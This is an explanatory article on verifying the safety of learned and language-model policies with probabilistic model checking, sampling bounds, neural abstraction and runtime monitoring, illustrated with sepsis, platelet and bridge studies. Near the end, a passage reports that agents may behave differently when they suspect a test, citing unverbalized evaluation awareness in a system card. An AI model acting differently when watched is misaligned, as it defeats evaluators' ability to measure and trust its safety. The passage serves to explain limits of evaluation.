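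In their driving example, there is no bug if an object may hit the car whatever the driver does. If the policy accelerates towards a wall, that state and every earlier state in the run are bugs, including the one 27 steps before, when the car turned a corner. The fault is the decision that took the car from a state where it could certainly avoid a crash to one where it no longer could. Jain and colleagues point out that earlier testing work outside the field of planning treated all unsafe behaviour as a bug, avoidable or not.

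Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, give every safe state the value 0 and every unsafe state the value 1:

$$V^*(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in U \\[2pt] \min\limits_{a}\; \max\limits_{s' \in T(s,a)} V^*(s') & \text{if } s \notin U \end{cases}$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. The equation resembles the one for the lowest crash probability, but it takes a maximum over outcomes instead of an average, as if an opponent chose the outcome. In a finite MDP, a state is safe in this sense exactly when its best-case bound over an unlimited horizon is 1, because any possible path to failure has a positive probability.

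This definition is demanding. Every route in the robot example carries some risk, so the start and both patches are unsafe states. The learned policy therefore commits no fault, even though a better policy would avoid most of its crashes. The definition works well where safety can be guaranteed, as with a car that can always stop before a wall. Elsewhere, the loss in the best-case bound is a more useful measure of a bad decision.

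To find faults, Jain and colleagues search for runs of the learned policy that end in failure, by steering the random outcomes towards danger. They then work backwards along each run and decide which states were safe. Their algorithm, TarjanSafe, found at least one fault in 86% of these runs, and almost always just one. Every run counted ended in failure, so the figure does not measure how often learned policies fail.

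TarjanSafe tries an action and follows all its possible outcomes. If any outcome is unsafe, it goes back and tries another action. At best, it examines only the states that a single safe policy would visit, but Schmalz and Jain prove that it can take exponential time. In their example, the states form a chain of layers with two states in each, and the algorithm has to follow every path through the chain. With 30 layers, there are 62 states and more than a billion paths.

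Another method, Prop-U, works backwards from the failure states. It marks a state as unsafe once every action there might lead to a state it has already marked. Its running time grows only linearly with the number of transitions, but the benchmarks had so many failure states that Prop-U ran out of memory while listing them.

Schmalz and Jain's new algorithm, iPI, avoids both problems. It builds a candidate policy by taking actions in a fixed order of preference, marks a state as unsafe when all its actions have failed, and keeps the marks for the next attempt. It stops when it finds no unsafe state under the candidate policy or when it marks the starting state. Every unsuccessful attempt marks at least one new state, so a model with $n$ states needs at most $n$ attempts. Each attempt takes $O(bm)$ time, where $m$ is the total number of actions across all states and $b$ is the largest number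 of outcomes of any action, so the total time is $O(bmn)$.

In experiments with a 12 GB memory limit, iPI decided almost all cases within a second, in models with up to 80 integer variables. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier benchmarks. On a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to dodge obstacles forever, iPI scaled exponentially better than TarjanSafe at confirming that states were safe. The two algorithms did not differ significantly on unsafe states, because both could usually prove the starting state unsafe without a deep search.

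These algorithms are fast because a single safe policy is enough to prove that a state is safe, and that policy may visit only a tiny part of the model. Value iteration has to build the model first, and in Jain and colleagues' experiments it almost always ran out of memory doing so. An engineer can therefore sometimes learn that a failure was avoidable even when the model is too large to compute the bounds.

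### What the bounds leave out

The bounds are the same for every agent in the model, so nobody can infer an agent's policy from them. A manager who knows only that the robot's value lies between 0.70 and 0.98 cannot tell whether the robot is careful or reckless.

The bounds also do not include a probability for either extreme. Counting policies cannot supply one, because the proportions depend on how the analyst models the actions. Four of the eight memoryless deterministic policies have the value 0.98, but if the two lanes of the long route were modelled as separate actions, eight of twelve would, with the same robot and the same bounds. To estimate how likely the worst case is, the manager would need evidence about how people build and train such robots.

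A safe agent may also be useless. Jain and colleagues deliberately ignore whether a policy reaches its goal, so they accept one that circles forever as long as it avoids failure. If the delivery robot could also stay parked at the start, the best-case bound on safety would rise to 1, even though the policy achieving it would deliver nothing.

An analyst can include the task by asking for the probability that the robot reaches the goal without crashing first. Kwiatkowska and Parker write such requirements with an "until" operator, which here means that the robot must stay out of unsafe states until it reaches the goal. If the robot can park, the probability of reaching the goal without crashing ranges from 0 to 0.98 over all policies, while the safety probability ranges from 0.70 to 1. A manager who needs both deliveries and safety would have to set a requirement for each.

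## How is the safety of one particular policy measured?

If the required level is 0.90, the delivery robot's bounds of 0.70 and 0.98 do not show whether it is safe enough to admit. The site manager needs the policy-specific value, which is the safety probability of the policy her robot follows. She can calculate it if she has a model of the site and can query the robot's software for its action in each situation. If she can only watch the robot work, she can estimate the value from a sample of runs. If the policy is a neural network with too many possible inputs to test individually, verification software can sometimes use the network's weights to prove limits on the value.

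### Building the induced Markov chain

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe an open-source tool that connects trained policies to Storm. It builds and solves the induced Markov chain in four steps:

1. Ask the policy for its action in the initial state.
2. Add the states that this action can lead to, with the probabilities from the MDP.
3. Ask for an action in each new state, and repeat until no new states appear.
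4. Have Storm compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the finished chain.

The delivery robot's learned policy answers "short route" at the start, so the tool adds the goal and the two patches and ignores the long route. On both patches the policy answers "brake", which adds the crash and completes the chain. Each state now has only one action, so the optimality equations lose their maximum:

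$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,\pi(s),s')\, x_{s'}$$

This is a system of linear equations, and it has one solution when $x_s = 1$ in the unsafe states and $x_s = 0$ in the states that cannot reach them. For the robot, the solution again gives a safety probability of 0.825.

The tool uses only the policy's answers, so it works for a neural network of any size or design. It also avoids every part of the MDP that the policy never enters. Gross and colleagues ran it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

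| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the MDP | Transitions in the chain | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 5 seconds |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 | 0.3 seconds |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 52 minutes |

The taxi and stock-trading policies reach only a small part of their models. In the collision task, where an agent dodges two moving obstacles, the policy can reach nearly every state, but fixing one action per state removes three quarters of the transitions and leaves a Markov chain. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but solved the chain in under four minutes. On a 12 × 12 grid, it failed on the chain as well. In the sepsis study, Gross describes the ability to skip the full MDP as the tool's core advantage.

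For a policy that chooses at random, each transition of the chain averages over the actions:

$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s,a,s')$$

For example, if the robot brakes on patch B with probability 0.7, its crash probability there is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compares this calculation with a shortcut that treats the policy as if it always took its most likely action. On a version of the collision task, the shortcut built 625 states in 1.5 seconds, while the full calculation built 15,625 states in 22 minutes, and both found a collision probability of 0.84 within 100 steps. But in a climbing game with falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 when the correct value was 1. Over an unlimited horizon, even a small chance of a bad move at every step can make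 a collision certain.

Some policies receive only part of the state. *COOL-MC* (2026), a later paper that applies the tool to bridge maintenance, handles them by passing the policy an observation $O(s)$ instead of the state $s$, so that the action is $\pi(O(s))$. A robot that cannot tell patch A from patch B must follow the same rule on both. On the short route, it is safe with probability 0.825 whether it always brakes, as the learned policy does, or always continues. Better training alone could not raise this to 0.95; the robot would first need a better sensor.

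A policy with memory is harder to evaluate this way because the evaluator has to include the memory in the state, and the chain may then need a separate state for every history. If the evaluator queries the policy in only some states, its choices in the others remain unknown, and the result is again a pair of bounds instead of a single value.

### Sampling runs

The evaluator can also let the agent run many times and count how often it stays safe. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a sufficient number of runs. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023), a paper on training neural networks to imitate an expert policy, applies it to learned policies. If every run has a score between $a$ and $b$, the average over $n$ independent runs is within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when

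$$n \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

A run scores 1 if it stays safe and 0 if it does not, so $b-a=1$. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 5,000 × ln 40 runs, or about 18,400. The learned policy would crash in about 3,200 of them.

The formula does not contain the number of states, so sampling works equally well for a simple robot and for an agent with a long memory and a network connection. The runs must be independent, though, and take place under the conditions in which the agent will work. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision, so an error of 0.001 takes about 1.8 million runs. A simulator may complete these overnight, but a real robot that needs ten minutes per delivery would have to drive non-stop for 128 days to complete even the first 18,400.

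Rare harms call for a different calculation. If an agent causes harm in a fraction $r$ of its runs, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$. To support the claim that $r$ is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs enough runs to make a clean record unlikely if the claim is false:

$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

About 30,000 runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that an agent causes harm in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. This is far fewer than the 184 million runs that Hoeffding's inequality would require to measure the rate to within 0.0001, because the evaluator is only checking whether the rate is below a limit. But the test is hard to pass, even for an agent that causes harm at half the permitted rate. Such an agent, which fails once in 20,000 runs, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000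 runs without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,400 runs for the same confidence.

The evaluator should also choose the number of runs, or a sound stopping rule, in advance. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) examines a rule, named after Chow and Robbins, that stops sampling once the confidence interval is narrow enough. The rule gave incorrect intervals for nine of 15 benchmark problems about expected values. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality were correct for three of the 15 problems and took too long to compute for the other twelve.

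### Enclosing a neural policy

Neither method is enough when an evaluator wants proof about a policy whose states are continuous or too numerous to list. Software can divide the states into regions and use the network's weights to work out what the policy might do anywhere in each region. This replaces the real system with a smaller model, called an abstraction, that includes everything the policy can do and usually some things it can't. The highest probability of failure in the abstraction is therefore an upper limit on the policy's probability of failure.

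*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) was an early paper on bounding the failure probability of networks that choose their actions at random. For each region of states, its software calculates the lowest and highest probability with which the network picks each action, and splits the region if these are too far apart. The result is an interval MDP, an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within ranges. An extension of PRISM then finds the highest failure probability over a fixed number of steps, using the least favourable probabilities within those ranges.

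The limits depended heavily on how the software drew the regions. In one benchmark, a paddle had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With eight-sided regions, the software proved in 33 minutes that the policy never fails from any starting position in the given range. Using rectangles took about as long but only showed that the failure probability is at most 0.63. For a car following another over seven steps, the limits ranged from 0.62, which took 29 minutes to compute, to 0.031, which took about two and a half hours. A high limit may therefore reflect a coarse abstraction rather than a dangerous policy. The horizons were short because the software typically couldn't check longer ones within three hours.

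More recent work removes the fixed horizon and also gives lower limits. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) group states by which conditions they meet, such as whether two variables add up to at most 1. At first, the only condition is whether the state is unsafe. The software computes the highest failure probability in this crude abstraction. If it is below the permitted level, the policy passes. Otherwise, the software looks for real runs that match the dangerous ones in the abstraction.

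A sequence of steps that leads to danger may match no real run, even though each step is possible from some state. For example, a dangerous step might require the network to choose "left" in one state of a group, while real runs enter the group only in another state, where the network chooses "right". The software then adds a question that separates the two states and tries again. In principle, this procedure always ends if there are finitely many states.

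Vinzent and colleagues tested the software on 32 combinations of tasks and policies. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons, and the tasks involved stacking blocks, sliding tiles and transporting packages. With 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each case, the software finished 16 of them. In six of these, it narrowed the failure probability to an interval no wider than 0.04, such as 0.17 to 0.19. In the other ten, it proved that the policy fails with probability at least 0.95. In ten of the 16 unfinished cases, it narrowed the probability only to between 0.1 and 1. Vinzent and colleagues also tried general-purpose model checkers, giving them the network as part of the model. Only one configuration of one tool, Storm, solved any cases, and it solved one.

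### Language models as policies

COOL-MC's method of asking for one action at a time also works for a language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turn each state into a written prompt, send it to the model, and convert the reply into an action:

$$\pi(s) = O\bigl(f(I(s))\bigr)$$

Here $I$ writes the prompt, $f$ is the language model, and $O$ extracts an action from the reply. This $O$ is different from the observation function $O(s)$ above. If it finds no valid action, it can return a default action. The policy under evaluation includes all three parts, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy with its own safety probability.

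In October 2025, Gross and colleagues reported results for five small models that run on an ordinary computer. The taxi had to reach a petrol station, and the trader had to avoid bankruptcy. In the third task, called Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of 4 × 4 squares with four holes, and the ice makes it slip sideways two times in three. The table gives the probability of failure for each model, and for a neural network trained on each task:

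| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score in the ice environment is misleading because its policy can never reach the goal. The goal is six moves from the start, and the policy's chain has only four states. The chain's ten transitions are consistent with always answering "up", which leaves the agent sliding back and forth along the top edge.

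Waiting for the models' replies took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took over four hours to produce a chain of 17 states on Frozen Lake. Language models normally choose their words partly at random. Gross and colleagues' software could not read the probabilities behind these choices, so they fixed the random seeds to make the same prompt always produce the same reply. The results therefore apply to the models with those seeds.

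A year later, Gross had two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write policy networks instead of acting as policies. Each received a formal model of the task and a requirement, and wrote out all the weights of a small network without any training. This is possible because simple combinations of neurons can express exact rules. If $f$ is a whole number, such as the amount of fuel left, then

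$$\max(0, f-c+1) - \max(0, f-c)$$

is 1 when $f$ is at least $c$ and 0 otherwise. COOL-MC and Storm then calculated the value of the finished network. This separates the slow language model from the evaluation, since the tool only has to query the small network.

Each model wrote three networks for each of three tasks. Before any corrections, all 18 networks reached the highest probability of success that any policy can achieve. This maximum was 0.822 for reaching the goal in Frozen Lake and 1 in the other two tasks, which were to complete two taxi jobs and to reach a target amount of capital. The tasks are small and publicly available, so the models may have seen them in training, as Gross acknowledges.

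The experiment also showed why an evaluator should not judge a policy by its share of correct decisions. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both jobs with certainty, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* likewise recommends evaluating learned policies over whole runs rather than counting how often they disagree with an expert.

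### Learning a Markov chain from the agent's runs

The methods above that calculate or prove a value need a model of the agent's surroundings. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, present a system that learns a Markov chain directly from recordings of an agent at work. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) places it within probabilistic model checking. ProbGuard describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, for example whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The system counts how often one state follows another and estimates the transition probabilities as

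$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from $s_i$ to $s_j$, $n_i$ is the total number of recorded moves from $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of next states that the designers consider possible. The added 1 keeps the system from treating a move as impossible just because it was never recorded. If a state has two possible next states and all eight recorded moves went to the safe one, the estimated probability of moving to the unsafe one is 1/10.

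PRISM then calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up its current state and intervenes if this probability is below a chosen threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

In household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks. With a threshold of 0.9, stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but also reduced task completion to 10.4%. Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and task completion to 47.7%. In simulated driving, a threshold of 0.3 gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms on safe drives. At 0.5, the system raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives.

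Wang and colleagues used 30 recordings per household task or driving scenario. With 30 recordings, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of up to about 0.25 in a directly sampled safety probability at 95% confidence. They calculate that limiting the error to 0.1 would take between 185 and 1,016 recordings for the driving chains. It would take between 530 and about 100,000 for the household chains, for which they use a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once. Their results show that a rough chain can still be useful for warnings, but they don't show that its probabilities are accurate.

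If the agent's next move depends on something that the yes-or-no questions leave out, such as an instruction from ten minutes earlier, the learned chain can be wrong however many recordings it is learned from. The chain also combines the agent's choices with the behaviour of its surroundings, so a change in either makes the recordings out of date.

### When a measured value stops applying

A policy-specific value applies only to one policy in one environment from one set of starting conditions. Retraining changes the policy, and even a change that looks like an improvement can make it unsafe. In one of the taxi experiments, Gross required that the taxi never carry a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel, until it had finished both jobs. The first network met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights to correct individual decisions, which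 raised the share of optimal decisions from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the edited network met the requirement with probability 0. The first network's result could not have revealed this failure. A check of the edited network did, and the model then repaired it.

New inputs can cause the same problem without any change to the policy. Six of the networks completed two taxi jobs with certainty, but when Gross added a third job, four completed it with certainty and two never did. The third job created states that the original task could not reach, so the earlier value did not measure what the networks would do there. Gross and colleagues also recalculated the value of a taxi policy for cars with different fuel tank sizes. When a language model runs behind an online service, the provider may also change the model without the evaluator's knowledge.

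An agent may also act differently when it suspects a test, like the robot that takes the long route only during inspections. More test runs would not help, since they reduce the random error but not the difference between the test and ordinary use. In its June 2026 system card for the language model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that rates of evaluation awareness "are significant, and not always verbalized", so an evaluator cannot rely on the model to mention its suspicion.

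Asking for one action at a time has the same weakness, because a language model that receives a prompt about holes in a 4 × 4 grid of ice could easily recognise it as a benchmark. An evaluator with a proof based on the network's weights is harder to mislead. The proof covers every input in a region, including those that occur only in ordinary use, as long as the evaluator has modelled the features that distinguish a test from it. Without such a proof, the evaluator has to make the test indistinguishable from real work or collect runs from real work, where failures do real harm.

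## How do the two kinds of evaluation compare on the same problem?

In February 2026, Gross used both kinds of evaluation on one model of hospital care for sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Gross first computed the best and worst outcomes over all treatment policies, then trained a neural network to choose treatments and evaluated it in the same model.

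### The sepsis model

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the model as a benchmark for learning algorithms, using the records of about 17,000 patients treated between 2001 and 2012. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and used 47 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to sort the blocks into 713 groups of similar conditions. In each block, the doctor chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which makes 25 possible actions.

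Gross's version has 717 states: the 713 groups, three states for the end of a run, and a starting state that leads to the groups in the same proportions as in real admissions. Death is the unsafe state, and every run ends in either survival or death, so the safety probability is the probability of survival, averaged over all incoming patients.

Choudhary and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities by counting transitions in the records, but only for treatments that doctors had given more than 20 times in a given state. For any other treatment, the model uses the average outcome of the common treatments in that state. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to guide real care.

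### Limits on every treatment policy

Gross used Storm to compute these limits over all policies:

| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever having severe organ dysfunction | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ dysfunction together with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Severe organ dysfunction | 0.4428 | Not reported |
| Low blood pressure | 0.5274 | Not reported |
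| Severe organ dysfunction together with low blood pressure | 0.1865 | Not reported |
| Death without earlier severe organ dysfunction | 0.0504 | Not reported |
| Death without earlier low blood pressure | 0.0532 | Not reported |

"Severe organ dysfunction" means a state in the top quarter on SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. "High lactate", a sign of metabolic distress, means lactate in the top quarter, and "low blood pressure" means blood pressure in the bottom quarter.

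The worst-case bound on survival is 0.633 and the best-case bound is 0.8751, a gap of about 0.242. Gross uses this gap to measure how much treatment decisions matter. If it were zero, every policy would save the same share of patients. But the gap is an average over patients, so it could be the same if treatment made no difference to half of them and changed the survival of the other half by 0.484. Bounds for each group of patients would show this variation, and the standard calculation already produces them.

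Gross describes several of the lowest probabilities as unavoidable harm. But a patient admitted with low blood pressure counts towards the 0.5274 immediately, before treatment can have any effect. The figure therefore combines patients who arrive with low blood pressure and patients who develop it later under any treatment.

### Different bounds, different policies

Each number in the table comes from a separate search over all policies, so two numbers may belong to different policies. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example with two desirable states and three actions. The first action reaches state 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches state 2. The second reaches state 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches state 1. The third reaches each state with probability 0.5. The separate maxima are 0.6 and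 0.8, but no policy attains both.

The sepsis results contain a similar conflict. Let $C$ be the probability that a patient survives without severe organ dysfunction, $D$ the probability of dying without it, and $F$ the probability of developing it at some point. Every patient falls into exactly one of these categories, so under any policy

$$C + D + F = 1$$

The table gives $C \le 0.4667$, $D \ge 0.0504$ and $F \ge 0.4428$. A policy that attains the minimum of $F$ must have

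$$D = 1 - 0.4428 - C \;\ge\; 1 - 0.4428 - 0.4667 = 0.0905$$

which is well above the minimum of $D$. In the other direction, a policy that attains the minimum of $D$ must have $F \ge 1 - 0.0504 - 0.4667 = 0.4829$. It puts at least four more patients in every hundred through severe organ dysfunction than necessary.

Gross presents 0.0504 as a minimum that holds however good the treatment policy is. The limit is correct, but the policy that attains it is best only by this measure. A death stops counting if the patient develops severe organ dysfunction first, so a policy can lower the figure by causing that dysfunction in patients before they die. If some treatment caused severe organ dysfunction in everyone, the minimum would be zero, and the policy that achieved it would be terrible. The same problem arises when counting deaths without earlier low blood pressure.

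A hospital that cares about several outcomes can instead ask, for example, whether any single policy achieves a survival probability of at least 0.85 while keeping severe organ dysfunction below 0.46. Etessami and colleagues give an algorithm that answers such joint questions in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and produces a suitable policy if there is one. That policy may have to choose actions at random, although randomness cannot improve a bound on a single outcome. In their example, the agent must reach state 1 with probability at least 0.55 and state 2 with probability at least 0.25. No single action is enough, but choosing the first and third actions with equal probability meets both requirements exactly.

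### A learned policy that matched the best case

The network that Gross trained achieved a survival probability of 0.8751, the same as the best-case bound. Its induced Markov chain still contained all 717 states, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045.

The training method made this match likely. The network first learned to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed from the full model. It then practised on 25,000 simulated patients with a shield, which replaced any suboptimal treatment the network chose with an optimal one, so the network only experienced the results of optimal treatment. The final check was still worthwhile because the copying could have failed, but it shows that the network reproduced a known solution, not that a learning algorithm would have found one. In the experiments of Choudhary and colleagues, the same learning algorithm, PPO, reached 0.86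 without this help after about 387,000 simulated patients.

Storm had already produced an optimal policy, but Gross also trained a network because Storm's policy is a list of actions for numbered states, while the network reads the 47 measurements and so could respond to patients who do not match any group in the model. The network could also be useful where the full model is too large to solve.

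The induced Markov chain gives details of this policy's behaviour that the bounds do not. About 21.6% of patients survive without receiving fluids or vasopressors at any point. The policy gives 54.1% of patients the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors at some stage, and 10.3% the maximum dose of both.

Gross also examined which measurements the network used. One method disconnects a single input from the network, rebuilds the chain and calculates how far survival falls. Survival fell most when the disconnected input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. A second method shuffles the values of one measurement between states and counts how often the chosen treatment changes. By this test, the previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding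 to the patient's condition.

Neither the bounds nor the survival probability of 0.8751 could have shown which inputs the network relies on. Two networks that choose the same treatment in every state have the same induced Markov chain, even if one uses all 47 measurements and the other relies mainly on the last dose. The difference can be found only by examining the networks themselves or giving them new inputs.

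Inside the model, relying on the last dose does no harm because the policy is already optimal there. It is risky for patients whose recent doses and present condition are not related in the usual way, for instance because another hospital treated them differently. These are also the patients for whom a network was supposed to be better than a list. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes testing for such weaknesses directly by changing a patient's measurements in a controlled way and checking whether the recommended treatment changes as clinical guidelines require.

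### Doctors, chance and other algorithms

Choudhary and colleagues had already evaluated several individual policies on the benchmark. The bounds make it possible to place their results on a scale from the worst policy to the best:

| Policy | Survival probability | Position between the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible | 0.633 | 0% |
| Random treatment | 0.78 | 61% |
| Clinicians, estimated from the records | 0.78 | 61% |
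| Sarsa | 0.79 | 65% |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 0.83 | 81% |
| Q-learning | 0.84 | 86% |
| Deep Q-Network | 0.86 | 94% |
| PPO | 0.86 | 94% |
| Best possible | 0.8751 | 100% |

The five named algorithms learned by trial and error in the simulated environment. In the original records, 77% of patients survived.

In the model, better decisions could improve on the clinicians' policy by about 0.09, while worse ones could fall about 0.15 below it. Most of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst cases therefore measures how much harm a policy could do by choosing badly. That matters when deciding whether to admit unknown software, but not when judging how far treatment could improve.

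Random treatment surprisingly does as well as doctors because of how the model handles rare treatments. A random policy often chooses something that doctors almost never gave, and the model treats that choice as a random pick from the common treatments. The worst-case bound of 0.633 therefore comes from the worst combination of treatments that doctors commonly gave, and it does not cover an agent that prescribes something no doctor would.

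Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, show how much the results depend on this rule. Only 2,238 of the model's 17,825 combinations of patient group and treatment have enough data, and the rule fills in the other 15,587. If every rare treatment led to death instead, the survival probability would fall from 0.78 to 0.008 for random treatment and from 0.78 to 0.416 for the clinicians' policy. The best case would remain at 0.8751, because an optimal policy can avoid rare treatments. The worst-case bound would be at most 0.008, so the gap between best and worst case would grow from 0.242 to at least 0.867 without any change in the data.

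Rare treatments might also be better than the common ones. Under the most optimistic assumption, the clinicians' policy could have a survival probability of 0.892, which is above the supposed best case. The data alone therefore cannot prove that even the best policy in the benchmark is better than the clinicians'. Evaluating one policy helps only if the policy keeps to treatments with enough data, and a score of 0.8751 does not guarantee that. In a state with only one common treatment, the averaging rule makes all 25 actions equally good, so an optimal policy could choose any of them.

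Choudhary and colleagues also tried a looser data requirement, accepting any treatment given more than five times in a state. The estimate fell from 0.78 to 0.77 for the clinicians and from 0.78 to 0.74 for random treatment, but the best case rose from 0.88 to 0.96. The researchers suspect that the optimal policy relied on rare treatments that had turned out well by chance. A search for the best policy tends to select actions whose results are overestimated, which is not a tendency of policies chosen for other reasons. A search for the worst policy would likewise favour treatments that had turned out badly by chance.

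### Platelets and bridges

In March 2026, Gross published two similar *COOL-MC* papers on learned policies, one for ordering blood platelets and one for maintaining bridges. Both compare the learned policy with the best case, but neither gives a worst case.

The first example concerns a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Platelets last about five days, so ordering too many wastes them, while ordering too few endangers patients. The model records the day of the week, the age of each unit in stock and any pending order. Each day takes two steps, one for the order and one for demand. Over 200 steps, or 100 days, the learned policy has a 0.029 probability of running out of platelets and a 0.0105 probability of filling the store, which risks waste. The lowest probabilities over all policies are about $3.14 \times 10^{-10}$ for running out and 0 for filling the store.

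These two minima also need to be interpreted separately. A blood bank that never orders platelets never fills its store, so it attains the minimum of 0, but it is certain to run out once its last units expire. The same policy provides the missing worst case for shortages, a zero probability of not running out. The gap between the best and worst cases is therefore practically one, from which the manager learns only that ordering platelets is important.

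The second study covers three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year, the agent chooses whether to do nothing, carry out minor or major maintenance, or replace each bridge, within a budget that renews every four years. Under the learned policy, at least one bridge fails with probability 0.0355, and at least one reaches a critical condition with probability 0.119. The lowest probability any policy can achieve is 0 in both cases. Gross made up many of the transition probabilities, so the figures don't describe real bridges.

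The papers do not give a reason for leaving out the worst cases. The amount of computation does not explain it, because Gross had already built and solved both full models to find the best cases, and the worst cases need only the same model with a maximum in place of a minimum. The papers aimed to judge and improve one policy, and the best case is more useful for that because it shows how much of the policy's risk is avoidable. A 3.55% risk of failure may seem less acceptable when another policy would have none. In the sepsis model, one patient in eight dies under the learned policy, but no policy could do better.

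The platelet and bridge policies were trained without the model checker, and both fell short of the best case. This supports the view that the shield contributed a lot to the perfect result in the sepsis study.

The three studies also show that the savings from evaluating one policy vary a great deal:

| Study | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the MDP | Transitions in the chain |
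|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 |
| Platelets | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 |
| Bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50,915,203 | 227,468 |

The platelet and bridge figures describe the chains that Gross used to calculate the risk of a shortage and of a bridge failure. The platelet policy keeps its stock within a narrow range, so its chain has less than 1% of the MDP's states. In the bridge model, most of the saving comes from the actions, because the MDP allows up to 63 combinations of maintenance work in each state and the policy chooses one. As either model grows, state explosion will eventually make the full calculation impossible. Adding a fourth bridge, for example, would multiply the possible combinations of conditions by ten.

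Examining the policies again produced findings that the bounds could not. In about half of the platelet shortages, the stock dropped from at least five units to zero all at once, so staff would have had no warning. In the rest, it first fell below five units, which would have given them time to react.

The bridge policy neglected maintenance towards the end of the 20 years because failures after that date did not affect its reward. Gross tested this by changing the policy's input so that it always indicated the last four years, and the probability of failure rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. The policy also relied too heavily on the state of bridge 1, which influenced its decisions most even when bridge 2 was in poor condition and the others were in good condition. When only bridge 3 was in poor condition, its state ranked sixth in influence among the seven inputs.

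### The trade-offs

| | Bounds over all policies | Value of one policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | A model that includes every action open to the agent, but no information about the agent | The policy's choices and a model, or a sufficient number of runs |
| What drives the cost | The size of the full model | The number of states the policy reaches and the time it takes to answer, or the number of runs |
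| Detail | Two probabilities for each outcome, with a policy that attains each | One probability for each outcome, the situations and actions that lead to it and, with access to a network, the inputs it relies on |
| Changes that void the result | New actions or different surroundings | New actions that the policy uses, different surroundings, any change to the policy, or starting situations outside the evaluation |
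| Typical failure | The gap is too wide to settle the question, or an extreme policy is one that nobody would use | The agent changes after the evaluation or behaves differently in use |

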